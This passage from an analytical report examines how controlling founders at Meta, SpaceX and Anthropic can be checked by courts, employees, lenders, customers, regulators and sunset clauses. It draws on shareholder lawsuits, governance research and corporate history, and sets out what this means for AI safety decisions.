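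Shareholders sued in Delaware. Court filings showed that Marc Andreessen, an investor on the committee negotiating for the other shareholders, had texted Zuckerberg advice during the talks. The company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his giving and still keep control for 20 years or more.

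The case ended without a judgment, but the outside shareholders got a result they could not have won by voting. That result also contributed to the 2026 dispute. If Zuckerberg had received non-voting shares in 2016, he could have sold some to pay a California wealth tax and would have had less need for a new plan.

Two union pension funds and two individual investors sued over that new plan on October 27, 2026. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all 12 directors of approving unfair terms, as Dina (2026) reported in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*. They say he bullied the special committee by threatening to leave California and to stop Meta from issuing any new voting shares. They also question the independence of the committee's three members. One of them, Tony Xu, had given at least $2 million to a campaign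 against the tax.

The investors call the threat to move empty, because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026. Their argument is only partly convincing, because moving could still have protected Zuckerberg from later taxes, and the directors wanted him near Meta's AI researchers regardless of the tax.

According to the complaint, Zuckerberg first asked for 20 non-voting shares for each existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this "excessive". The table shows estimates of the smallest stake he could have kept under each plan without losing any votes. These assume the company issues no other shares and that he could have sold all his non-voting shares under the first two plans.

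| Plan | Non-voting shares for each existing share | Zuckerberg's stake at the time | Smallest stake with all his votes intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 plan | 2 | 16% | 5.3% |
| His request in August 2026 | 20 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| Final terms, October 2026 | 1, with limits on sales | 13.4% | 12.1% |

Under the final terms, Zuckerberg can sell only a fifth of his new shares, or a tenth of his whole stake, before he has to start giving up votes. This is a large concession, and it will help Meta argue that the committee bargained seriously. Later distributions of non-voting shares could reduce the 12.1%, but only if Meta's share price rises enough.

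A recent ruling on another company may affect the case. Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, founders of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wanted a restructuring that would have let them keep control with as little as 2% of the equity, according to lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare's Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). On October 16, 2026, the Court of Chancery blocked the restructuring. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reported that the shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that Cloudflare's special committee acted to appease the founders. Meta's board approved its own plan three days after the ruling.

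The judge, Travis Laster, accepted that Cloudflare's committee was independent and had not been negligent, but he doubted its good faith. Sonnenfeld and Tian object in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (Tian, 2026) that Delaware's courts had previously treated bad faith as knowing neglect of duty, and that a founder's hot temper and a board's use of the messaging app Signal are nothing like that. They may be right about the precedents, but if shareholders always have to prove bad intent, a committee could hold dozens of careful meetings, give the founder what he wanted, and still protect the deal from a legal challenge.

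Cloudflare has appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court, which had not ruled as of November 19, according to Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026). If the court rejects Laster's reading of good faith, Meta will be able to rely more easily on its committee's approval. Meta can't use the law's other route, approval by outside shareholders, because they never voted on its plan.

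Meta asked for a full trial to be held before January 19, 2027, when its new charter was due to take effect. The judge refused and instead scheduled a hearing for early January on whether to block the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. That left little time for a ruling, because Meta's agreement with Zuckerberg required it to distribute the shares within five business days of the charter taking effect (Meta's *Form 8-K*, 2026), and a court can't easily take shares back once the public has traded them.

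Later in November, Meta agreed not to issue the shares while the case continues. The court has combined ten lawsuits into one and set a trial for April 2027, according to *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg’s Voting Power* (Scott, 2026). Meta has promised to defend itself, pointing out that an independent committee recommended the plan and the board approved it unanimously.

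If Meta loses, Zuckerberg will find it harder to keep his votes as his stake shrinks. But he will still have the votes to elect every director, and no judge will have considered how he makes decisions about AI models.

### Texas and private arbitration

SpaceX's shareholders would struggle to bring a case like Meta's or Boeing's. Texas passed a law in May 2025 that lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake of up to 3% before they can sue directors on its behalf. SpaceX chose 3%, or about $45 billion of stock at the valuation Tully used.

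New York State's pension fund, which helped bring the Boeing case, was among the funds that objected to SpaceX's terms before its IPO. Even if all those funds could sue together, they would have to put about 4% of the assets they manage into SpaceX to reach the threshold.

SpaceX also requires shareholders to take their own claims, such as a complaint that its prospectus misled them, to binding arbitration. A private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge, shareholders can't join together in a class action, and they have almost no right of appeal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recently begun to allow such terms. The pension officials knew of no other major American company that had adopted them for a public offering. SpaceX warned investors that the terms could make claims harder and more expensive to pursue.

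Arbitration could also keep safety failures secret. It usually takes place in private, so a dispute over what Musk knew about Grok's risks might never produce public documents or testimony. But SpaceX's terms bind only its shareholders, so they don't prevent a state from suing Musk. New Mexico did so on December 1, 2026, over child abuse images made with Grok, as MadRobot reported.

### Employees

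Employee protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2018, even though Sergey Brin, one of its controlling founders, had defended it. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter against the contract, and about a dozen resigned. They were protesting the use of AI in war, not the testing or release of a dangerous model. Google adopted a ban on weapons work as a result, but dropped it in 2025.

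A 2024 dispute at OpenAI was much more directly about safety, and the employees lost. The company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

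More than 700 people had threatened to quit in support of Altman, and they had a financial reason to want him back. Only a few left with Leike or soon after him. People who resign over safety usually give up future pay and stock, and for years OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman apologized for the term, and OpenAI dropped it the same month.

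Employees at a founder-controlled company could still delay a model by refusing to work on it. But they would have no independent board to support them, so they would need enough people to make the project fail. This will become harder if AI systems can do more of the work of the researchers who leave.

### Lenders and customers

Financial pressure led a controlling founder to give up control in 2019. Adam Neumann ran the office-rental company WeWork and had shares with 20 votes each when it filed to go public that August. Investors disliked the company's heavy losses and Neumann's power. WeWork was running short of cash, and a $6 billion loan from a group of banks depended on the IPO raising at least $3 billion. Neumann first cut his votes to ten per share. On September 24, he resigned as chief executive and accepted three votes per share, which ended his majority.

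He had the votes to refuse, but the company might then have run out of money, and most of his wealth was in its stock. Meta's position is very different because it makes large profits. Its need for more money even gave Zuckerberg more bargaining power in 2026, when he refused to support a large sale of voting shares. Anthropic depends much more on outside financing, but its lenders would be more likely to object to mounting losses than to a dangerous model that was selling well.

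Customers have had less success. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech and misinformation. Zuckerberg reportedly told his staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and its third-quarter revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier. The company made some concessions, including an outside audit of its hate speech controls, but Zuckerberg kept his authority over content. The boycott concerned users' safety, but not AI.

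A single large customer can do more harm to a company, but it may not want more safety. In 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models.

### Government

Governments don't need shareholders' votes to restrain a founder. In 2018, the SEC accused Musk of misleading investors with a tweet claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private. In the settlement, he agreed to pay $20 million and give up the chairmanship for at least three years, but he stayed chief executive.

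The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further with Facebook in 2019, after accusing it of violating an earlier privacy order. Besides paying $5 billion, the company had to set up a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. An independent nominating committee chose the privacy committee's members, and removing one required a supermajority. Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face criminal penalties for a false certification. He still held most of the votes, but the FTC said these requirements ended his "unfettered control" over decisions affecting users' privacy.

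The FTC's 2020 privacy order against Meta had mixed results. In 2023, the agency accused the company of failing to comply fully with the order and of misleading parents about a messaging app for children. Still, the order shows that a government can take one kind of decision out of a controlling founder's hands without taking away any of his shares. A similar order could give independent directors a veto over the release of AI models.

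California's agreement with OpenAI already gives a committee that power, and is the clearest case of a government creating an internal check on a company's AI safety decisions. But OpenAI has no controlling founder, and the state's attorney general had a say in its restructuring only because a charity controlled it. No charity controls Meta or SpaceX, so a government seeking similar terms there would need a new law or a violation serious enough to make the company settle, as the FTC had with Facebook.

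## Does founder control get worse with time?

Sumner Redstone was one of the most powerful people in Hollywood when his company, Viacom, adopted a dual-class structure in 1990. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit by Viacom's former chief executive and a longtime director alleged that he could no longer stand, read, write or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the equity but could not outvote him. The two sides settled before a court ruled on Redstone's competence, and he kept control. Two years later, his daughter Shari used the family's votes to defeat the directors of CBS.

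*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) uses the example of Redstone to argue that founder control becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, even if it was a good idea at first. Courts, employees and lenders rarely remove a controlling founder, so control can last for the rest of the founder's life. Mark Zuckerberg, who is 42, could still control Meta in 2077, when he will turn 93.

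### Why control might age badly

Investors often accept a founder having extra votes because they think the founder is the best person to run the company. That may stop being true as the founder ages or the business changes. Bebchuk and Kastiel cited Snap, whose founders were 26 and 28 when it went public in 2017 and could control it for fifty years or more. Skills may go out of date faster in AI, where someone who understood the dangers of chatbots may be a poor judge of systems that do their own research.

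A founder's aims can change too. Elon Musk once said that a quarter of the influence at OpenAI would satisfy him, but he no longer settles for that. Anthropic's founders have dropped their promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. People who trusted a founder because of such a statement have no vote when the founder reconsiders.

Heirs may lack the founder's skills or aims. Redstone had arranged for his votes to pass to a trust that would hold them for decades, and most of its trustees had no proven experience of leading large public companies. Inheritance sometimes works well. Sonnenfeld and Tian, who defend dual-class shares, praise the handover at Comcast from Ralph Roberts to his son Brian, who had spent years learning the business. But they also describe how decades of fighting among the Gucci founder's grandchildren nearly bankrupted the fashion company.

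Founders also tend to sell shares or give them away while keeping their votes. Zuckerberg owned about 16% of Facebook in 2016 and owns 13.4% of Meta now, but his share of the votes has stayed at about 60%.

A founder has little financial reason to give up control, even when it lowers the company's value. If ending Meta's dual-class structure raised the company's value by $100 million, Zuckerberg would gain $13.4 million as a shareholder, so he would be better off agreeing only if control were worth less than that to him personally. With a 5% stake, he would gain only $5 million. Founders therefore become less likely to give up control as their stakes shrink.

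### How a small stake changes a founder's choices

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary business decisions. In a decision that costs a company 100, a controller with 5% of the equity bears only 5 of the loss. If the decision also brings the controller a private benefit worth more than 5, the controller comes out ahead. More generally, a controller who owns a fraction *a* of the company gains from a decision that costs it *L* and brings a private benefit *B* whenever:

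**B > aL**

Private benefits include money, such as the profit from selling the company an overpriced asset. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) point out in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that they also include fame, political influence and the satisfaction of moving the world in a direction the controller favors. An AI founder might value being the first to build a superhuman system more than any sum of money.

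The loss a controller would accept for private gain grows faster as their stake gets smaller. For a private benefit of $100 million, a fall in the controller's equity from 30% to 25% raises the largest company loss they would accept from $333 million to $400 million, while a fall from 10% to 5% raises it from $1 billion to $2 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that more than 80% of the dual-class companies they examined would let the controller's stake fall below 10% without loss of control, and more than 30% would let it fall below 5%.

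This analysis covers only harm to shareholders. If a dangerous model harms the public and the company pays nothing, a founder who owns the whole company has no more financial reason to be careful than one who owns 5%. The size of the stake matters only if lawsuits, fines or lost customers make the company bear some of the loss. The table shows how large a private benefit must be for a controller to gain from a decision that does 100 of harm to shareholders.

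| Controller's stake | The company bears all of the harm | The public bears it and the company pays nothing | The public bears it and the company pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 20 |

When the harm falls on the public, a founder may favor a reckless release without gaining any private benefit from it. The release may earn a profit for every shareholder, so the other investors could approve of it too. In that case, narrowing the gap between votes and equity would do little, but making the company pay for more of the harm would affect every owner's decision.

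A small stake can also make a founder more willing to take risks. Bebchuk and Kastiel acknowledge an argument that owners with most of their wealth in one company may be too cautious, and that a smaller stake brings a controller's appetite for risk closer to that of investors who own shares in many companies. They think the costs of weak incentives outweigh this advantage. For people outside the company, more risk-taking may not be an advantage.

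### How dual-class companies change as they age

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste tested in 2024 whether investors' view of dual-class companies changes over time. According to a survey of the research by Adams and Ferreira, the three researchers matched 563 dual-class companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries. They then compared the companies' Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

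At the end of the year in which they went public, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20, about 14% higher than the others' 2.81. After controlling for other differences, Cremers and his co-authors found that the dual-class companies stayed ahead through the sixth year and were behind by about 0.2 from the seventh. Insiders' average equity fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, and the discount appeared mainly at companies where the gap between insiders' votes and equity had widened. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about shrinking stakes.

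Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Young companies traded at a premium of about 9% but lost it as they matured, and their profit margins, productivity and innovation declined relative to other companies. When mature companies announced that they would give all shares equal votes, their share prices rose by 4.4%. Young companies' share prices did not change after such announcements.

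Meta went public in 2012, so it is well past the age when the discount usually appears. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, so both would reach their seventh year in 2033.

These comparisons have a selection problem. When several investors want to fund the same company, its founder can insist on keeping control, while a founder with a weaker business has to accept one vote per share. Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues found evidence of this bargaining in nearly 6,000 US stock market listings between 1994 and 2019. Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money available, and after cloud computing reduced how much software companies needed to raise. Anthropic's founders obtained their special share when the company's revenue was growing quickly and investors were eager to buy.

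A high early valuation may reflect a promising company rather than the benefits of founder control. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because companies that looked exceptional when they went public would tend to become more ordinary under any voting structure. Matching companies by size and past profits can't fully solve these problems, because investors also judge the founder's talent and plans.

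A law that forces companies to change avoids part of the problem. Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, when companies with such shares made up about half of the Belgian stock market's value. Investors responded very positively at companies that had introduced unequal votes after their founding, and slightly negatively at those that had them from the start. But the law affected many companies at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other news.

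Dual-class companies look better when judged by shareholder returns. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) compares companies that went public between 1980 and 2024 with established companies of similar size and valuation. The table shows how far the newly public companies' returns were above or below those of the established companies over the three years after their first day of trading, or over a shorter period for those that listed most recently or left the market early.

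| Companies | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | +18.6% (309 companies) | −2.4% (3,025) |
| Other industries | −12.1% (615) | −13.8% (5,304) |
| All | −1.9% (924) | −9.7% (8,329) |

Dual-class technology companies did much better than single-class ones, but selection could again explain much of the difference. Three years is also too short to test whether founder control gets worse with time, because Cremers and his co-authors found no discount until the seventh year.

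Results also depend on what researchers measure. A review of US studies described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) found that dual-class companies had lower valuations on average but better operating results. It also found that buyers of their low-vote shares earned at least as much as other investors. Adams and Ferreira concluded in September 2026 that the evidence on value was still inconclusive, even though dual-class listings had become much more common.

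### Do founders stay too long?

Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found no clear evidence that extra votes keep chief executives in office longer. In the first ten years after listing, the original chief executive could expect to serve 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 years at a single-class one. Among founders, the difference was about seven weeks. Founders served about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, whatever the share structure.

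Another study in their survey, by Yifat Aran, Brian Broughman and Elizabeth Pollman, found that chief executives of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies lasted a median of 5.6 years after listing, compared with 4.4 years at similar single-class companies. Acquisitions explained the gap. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies and 16% of the dual-class ones, while chief executives left for other reasons at almost the same rate in both groups.

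Adams and Ferreira suggest that separating votes from equity may help a better leader take over, because a buyer who needs only the votes doesn't have to agree with the founder on a price for a large part of the company. The theory fits Meta poorly because Zuckerberg's high-vote shares become ordinary shares when he sells them, so a buyer wouldn't get his control with them.

Tenure is also a weak measure of control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but kept their votes. Researchers who count only chief executives would record a departure, even though the two could still choose the board. The averages are also weak evidence about founders who stay for a very long time. Only 21 founders in Adams and Ferreira's sample were still chief executive of a dual-class company 11 years after it went public, and Zuckerberg is still in the post 14 years after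 his company did.

### Evidence about harm to the public

The studies of value, returns and tenure measure outcomes for shareholders and executives. They can't show whether founder control makes a company's products safer, because a company can increase its value by taking risks with other people's lives.

Research on pollution comes closer. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010) compared the toxic emissions of 194 listed US companies between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies had better environmental records than the others, especially at the local level. Pascual Berrone and colleagues attributed this to the families' concern for their reputation in the places where they did business. Among companies without a controlling family, those whose chief executives owned more stock tended to have worse records. The incentive example predicts this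 when the public bears the harm, because an executive with a larger stake gets more of the profit from polluting.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found a related result in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to incur environmental penalties. Private companies backed by investment funds did no better than listed companies, which suggests that pressure from financial investors may have mattered.

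Both results give some support to the idea that owners who can resist investors may treat the public better. But neither study isolates the effect of extra votes or follows companies as their founders age. The results may also apply less to an AI founder, who may never meet the people a model harms, than to a family that may meet the people who drink from the river it pollutes.

### Clauses that end extra votes

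A sunset clause can end founder control without anyone having to take it from the founder. Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. Other sunset clauses depend on changes in the founder's stake, health or job.

| What ends the extra votes | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
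|---|---|---|
| A set date | Outdated skills and changed aims | It comes too late for a founder who is reckless early on |
| A stake below a set level | Weak financial incentives | The founder decides when to sell |
| Death or incapacity | Unprepared heirs | A founder can decline for years before anyone proves incapacity |
| Leaving a particular post | Control without responsibility | It gives the founder a reason to keep the post |

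Kim and Michaely found that two thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but most of these took effect only if the founder sold or transferred shares. Only 15% of the dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015 had moved to equal voting rights by the end of that period. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled companies were less likely than others to accept sunset clauses based on time or ownership.

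Sonnenfeld and Tian object that controlling shareholders are not "cartons of milk stamped with expiration dates". They looked at the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades. More than half had controllers who had stayed for over 20 years, all of whom had done better after their first decade. But this sample leaves out controllers who stayed and failed. Bebchuk and Kastiel's version of an expiration date would also let other shareholders keep a founder who was still doing well.

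A stronger objection is that clauses based on ownership can penalize founders for giving away shares. Anthropic's seven founders together own about a tenth of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2%. A clause that ended their special votes when their combined stake fell below 5% would make them choose between keeping the pledge and keeping control.

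For AI safety, when a sunset clause takes effect matters as much as whether there is one. If Meta had gone public with a seven-year limit, Zuckerberg would have lost his extra votes in 2019, almost four years before the company released its first LLaMA model. The same limit at SpaceX or Anthropic would not take effect until 2033, and Dario Amodei has warned that serious danger could come long before then.

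It also matters who gets the power after the founder. Boardroom Alpha describes a 2026 proposal by NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan for Meta to move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. Meta's board opposed it. The change would have given control to outside shareholders, and only about a quarter of their votes that year supported more oversight of Meta's AI data. A charter could instead transfer a founder's votes, when they expire, to a body responsible for the company's mission.

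### If the founder dies or leaves in 2030

Meta could remain under one person's control after Zuckerberg steps down or dies. Facebook warned investors in its 2012 prospectus that, if he controlled the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had chosen. In 2016 the company proposed issuing non-voting shares under terms that would have ended founder control after he stopped leading it, but it dropped the plan and the old terms stayed in place. Unless a new charter changes them, he could resign in 2030 and still elect every director, which would put him in a position similar to Page and Brin's at Alphabet.

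Meta has disclosed that Zuckerberg's holding companies own a majority of its votes. Whoever took over those companies after his death could therefore control Meta, as long as the shares kept their ten votes each. If they became ordinary shares, his heirs would have only about 13% of the votes. His agreement to live in California or near Meta's headquarters for eight years would still be in force in 2030, but it doesn't determine how long he keeps his votes.

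At SpaceX, Musk could also resign and keep control. Even if he had to give up all his restricted shares on leaving, he would still have roughly 80% of the votes, based on October's figures. SpaceX did not adopt the seven-year limit that pension officials had requested.

SpaceX's charter lets it issue high-vote (Class B) shares to Musk's family and related entities, so his heirs might be able to keep his control after he dies. If his Class B shares became ordinary ones at his death but other people's did not, the remaining Class B holders would elect most of the board, although they owned less than 1% of the company as of October. Musk's heirs would still have around 40% of the votes for the other seats because his equity is so large.

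One founder's departure matters much less under Anthropic's rules. If Amodei died or resigned, the other six founders could still direct 50.1% of the general vote, provided four of them agreed. A successor he had named might take his place in the group. His family would inherit his ordinary shares, which carry only about 1% of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect four of the seven directors, and its special share has no expiration date, as Lichtenberg notes.

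| | Founder dies in 2030 | Founder resigns in 2030 but keeps the shares | Who then chooses the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A chosen successor may inherit control | Zuckerberg keeps control | The board, which the holder of his votes can replace |
| SpaceX | His heirs may inherit control, or other Class B holders may gain it | Musk keeps control | The board, with most seats filled by Class B holders |
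| Anthropic (Amodei) | The other founders, and perhaps his successor, direct the special share | The same, and Amodei loses his say over it | The board, with most seats filled by the trust |

The new controller at Meta or SpaceX could be someone with no AI experience, and other shareholders could not vote on the choice. That person could replace the directors and, through them, the executives who approve model releases. At Anthropic, a new founder representative would need three allies to direct the special share, and even then could not remove the trust's directors.
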